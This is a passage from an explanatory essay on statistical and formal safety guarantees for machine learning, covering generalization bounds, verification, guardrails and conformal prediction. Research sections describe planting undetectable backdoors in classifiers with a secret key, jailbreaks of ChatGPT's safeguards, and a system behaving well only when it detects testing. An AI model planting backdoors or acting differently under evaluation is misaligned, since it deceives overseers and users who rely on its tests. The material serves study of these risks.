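with probability at least 1 − δ. Gastpar and colleagues cite results that the VC dimension of common networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so d = 1,000,000 is modest by current standards. To find the sample size for a gap of 0.01, set the formula equal to 0.01, square both sides and rearrange:

n = 10,000 × (1,000,000 × ln(2n/1,000,000) + ln(1/δ)).

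Since n is on both sides, we can solve this by repeated substitution. If we start with n = 10¹¹, the logarithm is 12.2 and the right-hand side is 1.22 × 10¹¹. Substituting that value gives 1.24 × 10¹¹, and further substitutions hardly change it. The bound requires about 120 billion examples, and ln(1/δ) makes no visible difference.

| Gap | Training examples for the VC bound, d = 1,000,000 | Test examples for the test-set bound, δ = 0.05 |
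|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 million | 6 |
| 0.1 | 730 million | 150 |
| 0.01 | 120 billion | 15,000 |

The formula still shows that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to d, and that a gap ten times smaller takes somewhat more than a hundred times as much data. Papers often shorten the formula to a rate, such as "the gap is of order √(d/n)", which drops the constant and sometimes the logarithm. A rate describes how fast the bound falls as n grows, but not how large it is at a given n. If one model's error is at most 10/n and another's is at most 10,000,000/n, both bounds have the rate 1/n, but the first reaches 1% at a thousand examples and the second at a billion.

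People misread the word "learnable" in a similar way. A class is PAC learnable if, for every target error and every δ, some finite sample size is enough for every distribution the theory allows. The definition does not require that number to be practical. Any finite list of models is PAC learnable, including the list of all networks of a given design with a million 16-bit weights. Under the training-set bound, that list requires about 55 billion examples for a margin of 0.01. Since computers store every network in a finite number of bits, nearly any fixed design is learnable in this sense, so someone who cites learnability as a safety argument has said almost nothing about the model they trained.

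### Universal rates

PAC theory is pessimistic because one sample size has to work for every distribution, even the worst. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) argues that this does not match practice, where someone training a model usually has one fixed data source and can collect more from it, and the error often falls much faster than PAC theory predicts. The paper proposes universal rates instead. A class is universally learnable at a rate R if some algorithm's expected error from n examples is at most C·R(cn) for every distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) describes this dependence as the major difference from uniform rates, whose constants must be the same for all distributions.

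Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, only three universal rates are possible when the class contains models with errors as close to zero as one likes. The expected error can fall exponentially, like 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. A class may have an exponential universal rate even if it is not PAC learnable.

The simplest example of an exponential rate shows why nobody can use such a rate as a guarantee. Take a finite list H, and let ε be the smallest nonzero true error of any model on the list. By the union bound, the probability that any model with nonzero true error fits all n training examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. For the factory's list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers, this bound drops below 5% after about 70,000 examples if ε is 0.01, but only after about 700 million if ε is one in a million. The factory cannot tell which case it is in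 because ε depends on the unknown distribution.

The class of all measurable functions, which covers practically any rule for assigning labels, is at the other extreme. Under mild conditions, there is an algorithm whose expected error goes to zero on every distribution as the sample grows. But for any algorithm and any rate of convergence, however slow, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's expected error is no smaller than that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) treats arbitrarily slow rates as the counterpart of not being learnable in PAC theory. The statement that an algorithm "converges to zero error" can therefore be true without indicating how large the error is at any sample size a developer could collect.

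Universal rates probably describe real learning curves better than PAC bounds do, but PAC bounds are more useful for certification. A PAC bound with explicit constants may be far too high, but anyone can calculate it without knowing the distribution.

### Bounds with usable values

Supporters of bounds can reply that this criticism is aimed at formulas, and that some recent bounds produce real numbers well below 100%. Zhang and Louis themselves name several exceptions, including a PAC-Bayes bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. It starts from the probability P that a network with random weights would get every training label right. If we then pick a function at random from those that fit, in proportion to their prior probability, its population risk ε satisfies

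−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1),

with probability at least 1 − δ over samples and 1 − γ over the random pick. If P is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, n is 10,000 and both δ and γ are 0.05, the bound is 13%. The probability looks absurdly small, but only its logarithm counts, and it is spread over 10,000 examples.

On handwritten digits, Zhang and Louis found an error bound of 14.2% for a simple network with a test error of about 3%, and a bound of 10.1% for ResNet-50, which had a test error of 1.4% to 2.5%. After they scrambled the pixels so that no usable signal remained, the simple network's error rose to about 50% and its bound to 53.2%. They approximate P by treating the network as infinitely wide, and the guarantee applies to a randomly chosen function instead of the trained network. Researchers have also obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models, and newer certificates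 are meant to cover unmodified networks.

Some criticisms of tight bounds matter only when the bounds are used to explain why a network generalizes. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues published unusually tight bounds based on compressing a network. Zhang and Louis object that most of the bound's numerical value comes from the compressed network's training error, and that the complexity term stays almost flat as the training set grows. They conclude that the bound reflects the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes. This objection doesn't matter to an assessor who intends to use the compressed network, provided that the bound is valid and low enough.

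Whether an error bound of 14% is low enough depends on the application. It could be useful for sorting holiday photographs, but it is 1,400 times too high for the shuttle, which requires 10⁻⁴ (0.01%). Even if every random network fitted the data perfectly (P = 1), the formula would still give a bound of 0.15% with 10,000 examples.

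## The case that safety needs another kind of guarantee

The shuttle could meet its bound of one missed person in 10,000 even if every miss involved someone in dark clothing at dusk, and a person who wanted to cause an accident could find this out and dress that way. Some researchers conclude that an average over encounters is the wrong kind of guarantee for safety. They want one that covers every input in a stated domain, or every action before the system takes it.

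Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that adversaries do not pick their inputs at random. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed testing. A system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Even a million safe test miles may not predict a self-driving car's later safety if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

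The alternatives come in several forms, with invented figures here for the shuttle.

| Type of guarantee | What it might state about the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Generalization bound | The classifier misses at most 1 in 10,000 people, averaged over encounters like those in the test |
| Proof over a domain | At every speed up to 2 metres per second, the shuttle stops within 3 metres |
| Guaranteed safe AI | In every situation that a model of the yard allows, the probability of hitting a person is below the limit |
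| Run-time bound | If the shuttle moves forward now, the probability of hitting a person is at most 1 in a million |

### Proofs over a domain

Formal verification means proving that a system has some property for every input in a stated domain. Suppose the shuttle's brakes engage half a second after the scanner detects an obstacle, and then slow the shuttle by 1 metre per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it travels 0.5v metres before the brakes engage and v²/2 metres afterwards. Both distances grow with v, so at speeds up to 2 metres per second the shuttle stops within 1 + 2 = 3 metres. If the scanner detects every obstacle at 4 metres, we can conclude without using a sample, an average or δ that the shuttle never hits a stationary obstacle at those speeds.

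*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares proofs of this kind with statistical classifiers. An AI system proposes changes to its own weights, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. One type of gate is a classifier that predicts from a few features whether a change is safe. The other, a "ball verifier", starts from a controller that stays at least a distance m from every obstacle on a list of journeys. If changing the weights by one unit moves the controller's path by at most L, a change smaller than m/L cannot cause a collision on any of those journeys. With m = 0.5 metres and L = 2 metres per unit, the verifier accepts every change smaller than 0.25 units.

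Scrivens proves that if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features, a classifier cannot accept any safe changes without some chance of accepting unsafe ones. In one calculation, a gate considers a million changes, and its false acceptance rates may total at most 1. The best classifier's true acceptance rates then total about 87, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of the safe changes.

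Much of this gap seems to come from the information each gate receives. The ball contains only safe changes, so the overlap disappears once a gate can measure the distance from the original weights. A classifier with that distance as a feature could use the same rule as the verifier.

Scrivens concedes that both gates are restricted to a domain and need revalidation if it changes. The classifier's guarantee is probabilistic and holds for its training distribution, while the verifier's is certain and holds for the listed journeys. But a generalization bound also gives information, on average, about unlisted journeys from the same source, which the ball verifier does not.

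Certainty is also harder to get for larger models. Scrivens tried the ball verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable weights. L was estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five as a margin, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being high enough. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, but if they were a random sample, they would support only a failure rate of at most 6% at δ = 0.05. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, which has little to do with harm.

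### Cheaper proofs

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor it required. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that the proof took years of expert work. Language models can now write much of such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if they sometimes write nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

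Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest results so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. They started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes, and turned them into formal statements that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them.

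EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so any sample would include only a negligible share of them. A billion random inputs without a crash would bound the crash rate at about 3 in a billion at δ = 0.05, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, which is good evidence that software can pass tests on sampled inputs and still have serious faults.

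The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, with a model of Linux and a fixed memory budget. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported an end-to-end proof for a Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about software covers what a program does with its input, but safety usually depends on what happens in the world afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components:

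- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not

The guarantee can therefore be probabilistic. Unlike in a generalization bound, the probability comes from an explicit model of the world, which should cover all future effects relevant to the specification.

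Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10. Standardized tests are at level 2, a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. World models range from level 0 to 5. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, it has been proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 0, there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. A generalization bound seems to belong at level 0, because it applies to whatever distribution produced the sample.

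They list a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalize as one way to extrapolate from limited tests. But they argue that all such evidence depends on the test inputs being similar enough to the inputs the system receives in use.

Some of the proposed applications are modest, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Others, such as a medical diagnosis system with a model of the human body, are far beyond what anyone can currently specify.

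### Bounds on a single action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that nobody can check a general-purpose system in every possible context in advance. It proposes calculating a bound for each action the system considers while it runs, and blocking the action if the bound is too high.

The system keeps a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Each theory yields an estimate of the probability that the action will cause harm. The system uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, because averaging could hide a high estimate that is correct but comes from only a minority of theories. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories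 above it.

Suppose the shuttle is about to pass a parked truck and has four theories about whether someone may step out. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The average probability of harm is about 1.2%. With α = 0.05, theories A, B and C qualify, and the highest estimate is 5%. Lowering α to 0.005 also admits theory D, which raises the highest estimate to 60%, so the shuttle waits.

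The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability (its probability before any data arrived). Since the true theory generates the data, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If that never happens, the theory's probability always stays above α, so the theory stays on the plausible list. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time, even if the data are not i.i.d.

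This is a stronger kind of statement than an average over inputs, but it still depends on the confidence parameter δ and requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. With α = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the true theory needs a prior probability above 0.1.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

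The 1,024 theories had equal prior probability, so at δ = 0.05 the guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. That is at the overcautious end of the range, and a guardrail that blocks almost everything is not much more useful than a vacuous bound. Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. If each of 25 actions independently has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

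### Objections to proofs, and whether they also apply to bounds

A proof about a model of the world applies to the real world only when the model's assumptions hold. The shuttle's proof assumes a dry yard. If rain halves the shuttle's braking power, it needs 5 metres to stop from top speed, so it can hit an obstacle that the scanner detected 4 metres away, even though the proof is still valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the calculation can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the shuttle makes ten decisions per second, or 36,000 per hour, and ε is one in a million. The guarantee then allows a 3.5% chance of violating the specification each hour, about 350,000 times the shuttle's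 limit of 10⁻⁷. To meet the limit, ε would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹². Such a figure has to come from observation, not from the proof, and this brings back the problem of showing that failures are very rare.

This objection applies equally to generalization bounds when the distribution changes. Dalrymple and colleagues answer it the same way supporters of bounds do, by saying that their assumptions are at least explicit. A world model requires more assumptions, because someone has to describe how the yard works, while a bound needs only a sample from it. But explicit assumptions are easier to monitor, and a shuttle with a rain sensor, for example, can slow down when the ground is wet.

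The second difficulty is that many harms have no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimizes for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm.

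Even ordinary software specifications go wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from the premise, including the false one. They also cite tests in which specifications by leading models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. A correct specification may also be too narrow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A program proven never to crash can therefore still give wrong results.

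Bounds have a version of this problem, since someone has to choose the loss. But the loss needs a value only for the sampled cases, and people can often judge individual cases even when they can't write a general definition that covers them. Verification sometimes relies on samples for the same reason. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The interpreter gave the same result as the standard one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but this evidence that the description matches real Python is an average over random programs.

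The last objection affects proofs much more than bounds. Verifying software does not verify a learned model's judgement. For example, a proof that the shuttle's image library never crashes does not show that its classifier recognizes people. Proving that the classifier reports a person in every image that contains one would require a formal definition of those images, and developers use machine learning here because nobody can write one. Local robustness certificates cover only small changes to a given input.

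Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. "The car does not hit anyone" is easier to formalize than "the classifier is right". But if the car depends on its camera to detect people, the world model has to describe how people appear in its images, which is just as hard to formalize. A test-set bound avoids this difficulty because it uses the classifier's measured errors on labelled examples. For the shuttle, a proof can cover the brakes at every speed, but how often the camera misses people still has to be estimated from data.

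## Average error and the error on one input or one group

The shuttle's miss rate is an average over encounters. If everyone in the yard meets the shuttle equally often, a rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the classifier misses each person once in 10,000 encounters, or that it misses one person in 10,000 every time.

### Dividing by the group's share

Let G be a group of inputs that makes up a share p of the distribution D, and let R_G(h) be the model's average loss within that group. The population risk is a weighted average of the losses inside and outside the group:

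R(h) = p · R_G(h) + (1 − p) · R_rest(h).

The loss outside the group cannot be negative, so

R_G(h) ≤ R(h) / p.

This limit is the best possible without more information, because all the errors may fall in the group. Suppose 5% of the factory's parts come from one supplier. The training-set bound of 10.3% limits the error on that supplier's parts to 206%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The classifier could mislabel every one of those parts, along with one in 18 of the others, and the bound would still hold.

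| Group's share of cases | Limit on the group's error if R(h) ≤ 10.3% | If R(h) ≤ 3.2% | If R(h) ≤ 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 100% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 100% | 64% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 2% of parts are defective, a classifier that labels every part "sound" has an average error of only 2%, but its error on the group of defective parts is 100%.

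The inequality's advantage is that it limits the error on all groups at once, including those nobody thought of, whenever the bound on R(h) holds. But this limit can be much looser than one computed from data on the group itself. Suppose the 10,000 test photographs include 500 from the supplier, and none of the classifier's 200 mistakes are among them. Dividing the 3.2% bound by the supplier's share gives 64%. Applying the test-set bound to the 500 photographs alone gives 0.6%, provided that somebody chose this group before looking at the results.

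When the model makes no mistakes, the two methods agree. The overall bound is then ln(1/δ)/n, and dividing it by p gives ln(1/δ)/(np), where np is the expected number of group members in the sample. If 1% of the shuttle's 30,000 encounters involved a wheelchair user, there are about 300 relevant encounters, which give an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate for wheelchair users.

### Guarantees for each input

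Conformal prediction has the same weakness, since marginal coverage is also an average over inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

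A bound on average error also limits the share of inputs with high error. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) applies Markov's inequality to the probability of a miss at each input. If this probability averages at most α, then for any share s, at least 1 − s of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/s. With 95% average coverage, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. If the statement must hold for 95% of inputs, the guaranteed coverage drops to zero.

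Colombo also derives a bound that uses the variance of coverage across inputs. On four data sets, with 95% target coverage, the estimated variances were between 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.01 would raise the guaranteed coverage for 90% of inputs from 50% to 65%. However, the version that uses an estimated variance assumes a known limit on the estimation error at every input. This assumption seems close to the per-input knowledge that the method is meant to replace.

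The ideal would be exact conditional coverage, meaning that for every distribution and almost every input x, the prediction set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α given x. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method achieves this. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method with this property produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero, such as an exact value of a continuous measurement.

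Suppose the outcomes in a tiny region around x are completely different from those nearby. If the region is small enough, the sample almost certainly contains nothing from it, and the data look just as they would if the region were normal. A method that works for every distribution has to allow for any outcomes there, so its interval at x has to include each possible value, however extreme, with probability of about 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting the per-input requirement as an average requirement over a different class of distributions.

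The same reasoning applies to the error rate on one new photograph. Without assumptions, any valid upper limit must be 100% for all but about a fraction δ of samples. This problem disappears if inputs repeat, because a developer can, for example, test a machine with 20 settings many times at each setting. The problem is also smaller if we assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

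### Guarantees for every large group

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker requirement. The method's coverage would have to be at least 1 − α, under every distribution, in every group that makes up at least a share p of cases. Smaller groups could still get bad predictions.

One way to meet this requirement is to use the division inequality in reverse. If the overall probability of a miss is at most αp, the probability of a miss within any group with probability at least p is at most αp/p = α. To get 95% coverage this way in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, the method has to aim for 99.5% coverage overall.

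Barber and colleagues proved that essentially nothing better is possible. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest average interval length that someone who knew the distribution could achieve with marginal coverage 1 − a. If no single input has positive probability, any method that meets the requirement has

expected length ≥ the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαp).

At c = 1, the right-hand side is L(1 − αp), the length of the 99.5% interval in the example. Smaller values of c correspond to an odd alternative that uses even wider intervals but sometimes returns an empty set at random.

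How much longer the intervals must be depends on how common extreme outcomes are. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution around a known mean, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations long, and the theorem requires at least 5.61, or 43% more. For a Cauchy distribution, where extreme values are far more common, the intervals must be ten times as long as the 95% interval.

The proof shows that protecting every group of inputs also means protecting every set of input–outcome pairs of the same size. For example, the 10% of patients whose blood pressure reacted most unexpectedly may have nothing in common that a doctor could see beforehand. But in a huge finite pool drawn partly from these patients and partly from the rest, everyone has a slightly different medical record, so a list of records can pick out exactly the patients with unexpected reactions. Within the pool, they are therefore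 a group defined by inputs alone, and the method has to cover 95% of them.

A sample from a large enough pool is almost indistinguishable from a sample of the original population, so the method must cover these patients in the original population too. Because these patients have the extreme outcomes, the intervals must be wide for everyone.

### Groups named in advance

The requirement can be met if the groups are listed in advance. If the groups do not overlap, split conformal prediction can use a separate calibration sample for each. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 calibration points, because with fewer the method returns an infinite interval. Barber and colleagues also give a version for overlapping groups that assigns each input the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group it belongs to.

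For error rates, developers can apply the test-set bound to each group and divide δ among the groups. The earlier test with 10,000 photographs had a margin of 1.2 percentage points at δ = 0.05. For the bounds for 20 suppliers to hold together with that same margin, the factory needs about 20,000 photographs per supplier, or 400,000 in total. If it divides the original 10,000 photographs equally among the suppliers, the margin for each is 7.7 points.

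The list of groups can even be infinite if it is simple enough. For example, it can contain every ball, meaning every set of inputs within some distance of a central one. This would give a patient a guarantee for "people like me". Barber and colleagues measure the richness of such a list by its VC dimension, which for balls is one more than the number of measurements per input. Their method's intervals are close to the best of their type when the VC dimension is small compared with p times the number of calibration points, apart from logarithmic factors.

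If each data point has more than about twice as many measurements as there are data points, no method that allows for exchangeable data (data whose order carries no information) can do better than dividing the average error. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so for balls in raw pixel space this limit applies with up to about 75,000 data points.

A model that outputs probabilities can be trained for multicalibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 30% of the parts it rates as 30% likely to be defective are defective. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every part a 2% probability is calibrated if 2% of parts are defective. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap.

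*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed for multicalibration with error ε grows roughly like 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes about a thousand times as much data instead of a hundred. The number of groups matters much less, since the upper bound depends only on its logarithm. If the list of groups is fixed and short, the rate returns to 1/ε², although the constant may grow exponentially with the number of groups.

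The paper weights each group's error by the group's share of cases, p, so an overall error of ε allows an error of ε/p within the group. With a multicalibration error of 1%, the predicted probabilities for a group that makes up 1% of cases can therefore be completely wrong.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, instead aim for good coverage in most groups. They draw a group at random, such as the neighbourhood of a random input, and consider the probability of a miss within it. They guarantee that the k-th power of this probability is at most αᵏ on average. With k = 1 this is close to ordinary marginal coverage, while larger values of k penalize groups with many misses more heavily.

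For k = 2, the method assigns two calibration points to each random neighbourhood and measures how often the prediction sets miss both. The probability of two independent misses in a neighbourhood is the square of its miss rate, so these pairs give information about that square without repeated measurements of any one input. The method then makes the sets just large enough to keep the frequency of double misses below α², with a small correction.

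By Markov's inequality, the chance that a random neighbourhood has a miss rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, this is 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3. For k = 2, Lee and Ren can therefore guarantee at least 80% coverage with probability 75%, setting aside a small error from estimating the neighbourhoods' sizes. The same people may be in the other quarter of neighbourhoods every time.

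For all these methods, someone has to choose the groups or the rule that defines them. The shuttle's developers can set a limit for people in dark clothing at dusk only if they think of that group and record clothing and lighting in their data.

### Consistency across repeated tries

Even on a single kind of question, average accuracy can hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

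The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. All five scored 100% when one success per family was enough.

A single-try error of 3% amounts to about 16 wrong answers out of 544. These could all fall in the same four families, leaving the other 132 unaffected, or each could fall in a different family, affecting 16 of the 136 (12%), and repeated tries can affect more. A user can't tell from a bound on average error which of these to expect. The errors also clustered by type, and visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models.

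These percentages do not estimate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because the exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The gap between the two scores is still informative because both come from the same exam.

### Inputs that somebody chooses

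An attacker can choose an input that almost never occurs in a sample. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor. Using a secret key, it can get the classifier to approve any application by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the requested amount.

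Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor is possible for every training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on these functions. Anyone with the key can easily change the backdoored classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly. No efficient algorithm limited to querying the honest and backdoored classifiers can find an input on which they differ without the key.

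A second theorem applies even when someone can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. For one type of network with a single hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can detect a backdoor, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

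The bank's test-set bound is valid for the backdoored classifier. If the honest version mislabels 2% of 10,000 test applications, the backdoored one will almost certainly do the same, and the bound is 3.2% for both. Testing a million more random applications would not help, because applications altered with the key are a vanishingly small share of the distribution. In the division inequality, p is practically zero for these applications, so the bound on average error does not limit the error on them.

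The theorems show what a dishonest trainer could do, not how common backdoors are, and the result about full inspection is a proof of concept for simple networks. The bank has defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. It could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure with properly random numbers, or add noise to each application before classifying it. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be.

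### What robustness certificates leave out

Unlike a bound on average error, a local robustness certificate applies to an individual input. It proves that a classifier's output stays the same for every change to that input up to a certain size, but not that the output is correct. People sometimes assume that it proves both. This reverses the mistake they make with averages, because they read a statement about one input's surroundings as a statement about accuracy.

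Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is certified as robust on every input, however often it is wrong. In the factory, a classifier that always answers "sound" would be perfectly robust and would miss every defect.

A certificate also does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input. If an attacker has changed a photograph to make the classifier give a wrong answer, the certificate may show that further small changes will not correct that answer. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates help attackers who can see them by showing where not to search for a successful attack.

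The size of a certificate can also mislead, because it depends on how we measure changes. Suppose a certificate for the 224-by-224 photograph covers all changes with a total (Euclidean) length of up to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers changes of only 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, per value, which is a third of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Such a certificate is also unlikely to cover a slight rotation of the picture, because rotation alters many pixels at once.

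Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that even limited protection is better than none. They accept this but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and lead them to neglect other defences. This prediction is plausible, but they do not test it.

Developers can combine certificates with labelled test data by counting a test photograph as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and has a certificate of the required size. They can then apply the test-set bound to the failures, which gives an upper limit on the average error even if an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every photograph. This limit still applies only to the average over photographs, and it does not cover larger changes.

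### Uses for an average

For some decisions, the average error is the right quantity. An insurer that covers a fleet of shuttles pays for all their accidents. If the fleet has a million encounters a year and the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁴, the insurer can expect at most 100 misses a year, regardless of which people are missed. If the misses cost about the same, it can base its premiums on that number.

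Regulators use averages too. The FAA, for example, limits the average probability of a failure per flight hour. Developers can also demonstrate that a system meets a limit on average error, whereas no one can guarantee its error on every input without making assumptions.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses averages altogether, but how strong it is depends on who bears the losses. The insurer can offset many misses in one group against few in another, but the person whom the shuttle always misses and the young patient whose doctor's predictions are always wrong have nothing to offset their losses against. Even an insurer needs more than an average if people can profit from causing errors, as with the bank's loans.

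A regulator could therefore set limits for a few named groups in addition to the overall limit. Suppose it required a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴ in each of four groups, such as children and people in dark clothing at dusk, with all four bounds holding together at δ = 0.05. The developers would need about 44,000 encounters without a miss in each group, compared with 30,000 for the overall average. They would have to seek out the rarer encounters, because a group that makes up 1% of encounters would otherwise require about 4.4 million encounters in total.

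## What the confidence level covers

The shuttle's developers could report that its classifier misses at most 1 in 10,000 people "with 95% confidence". The 95% describes the procedure that produced this limit. Readers can easily mistake it for a fact about the classifier, or for the probability that the reported limit is correct. If the developers repeated the test many times, with a fresh sample of 30,000 encounters each time, at most 5% of the samples (the confidence parameter δ) would lead them to a false limit.

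### A property of the procedure

δ is unrelated to the model's failure rate. The factory's bound of 3.2% and the shuttle's bound of 0.01% both have δ = 0.05, although one allows 320 times as many errors as the other.

δ limits how often a procedure gives false bounds, but it is not the probability that a particular bound is false. Suppose an inspector ignores the data and rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the inspector reports that the model's error rate is zero. Otherwise, the inspector reports that the error rate is at most 100%. The second report is always true, so for every model the inspector gives a true bound at least 95% of the time, which satisfies the definition with δ = 0.05. But a report of zero is false for any model that ever makes a mistake. Real bounds use the data, but δ alone does not distinguish them from the inspector's bounds.

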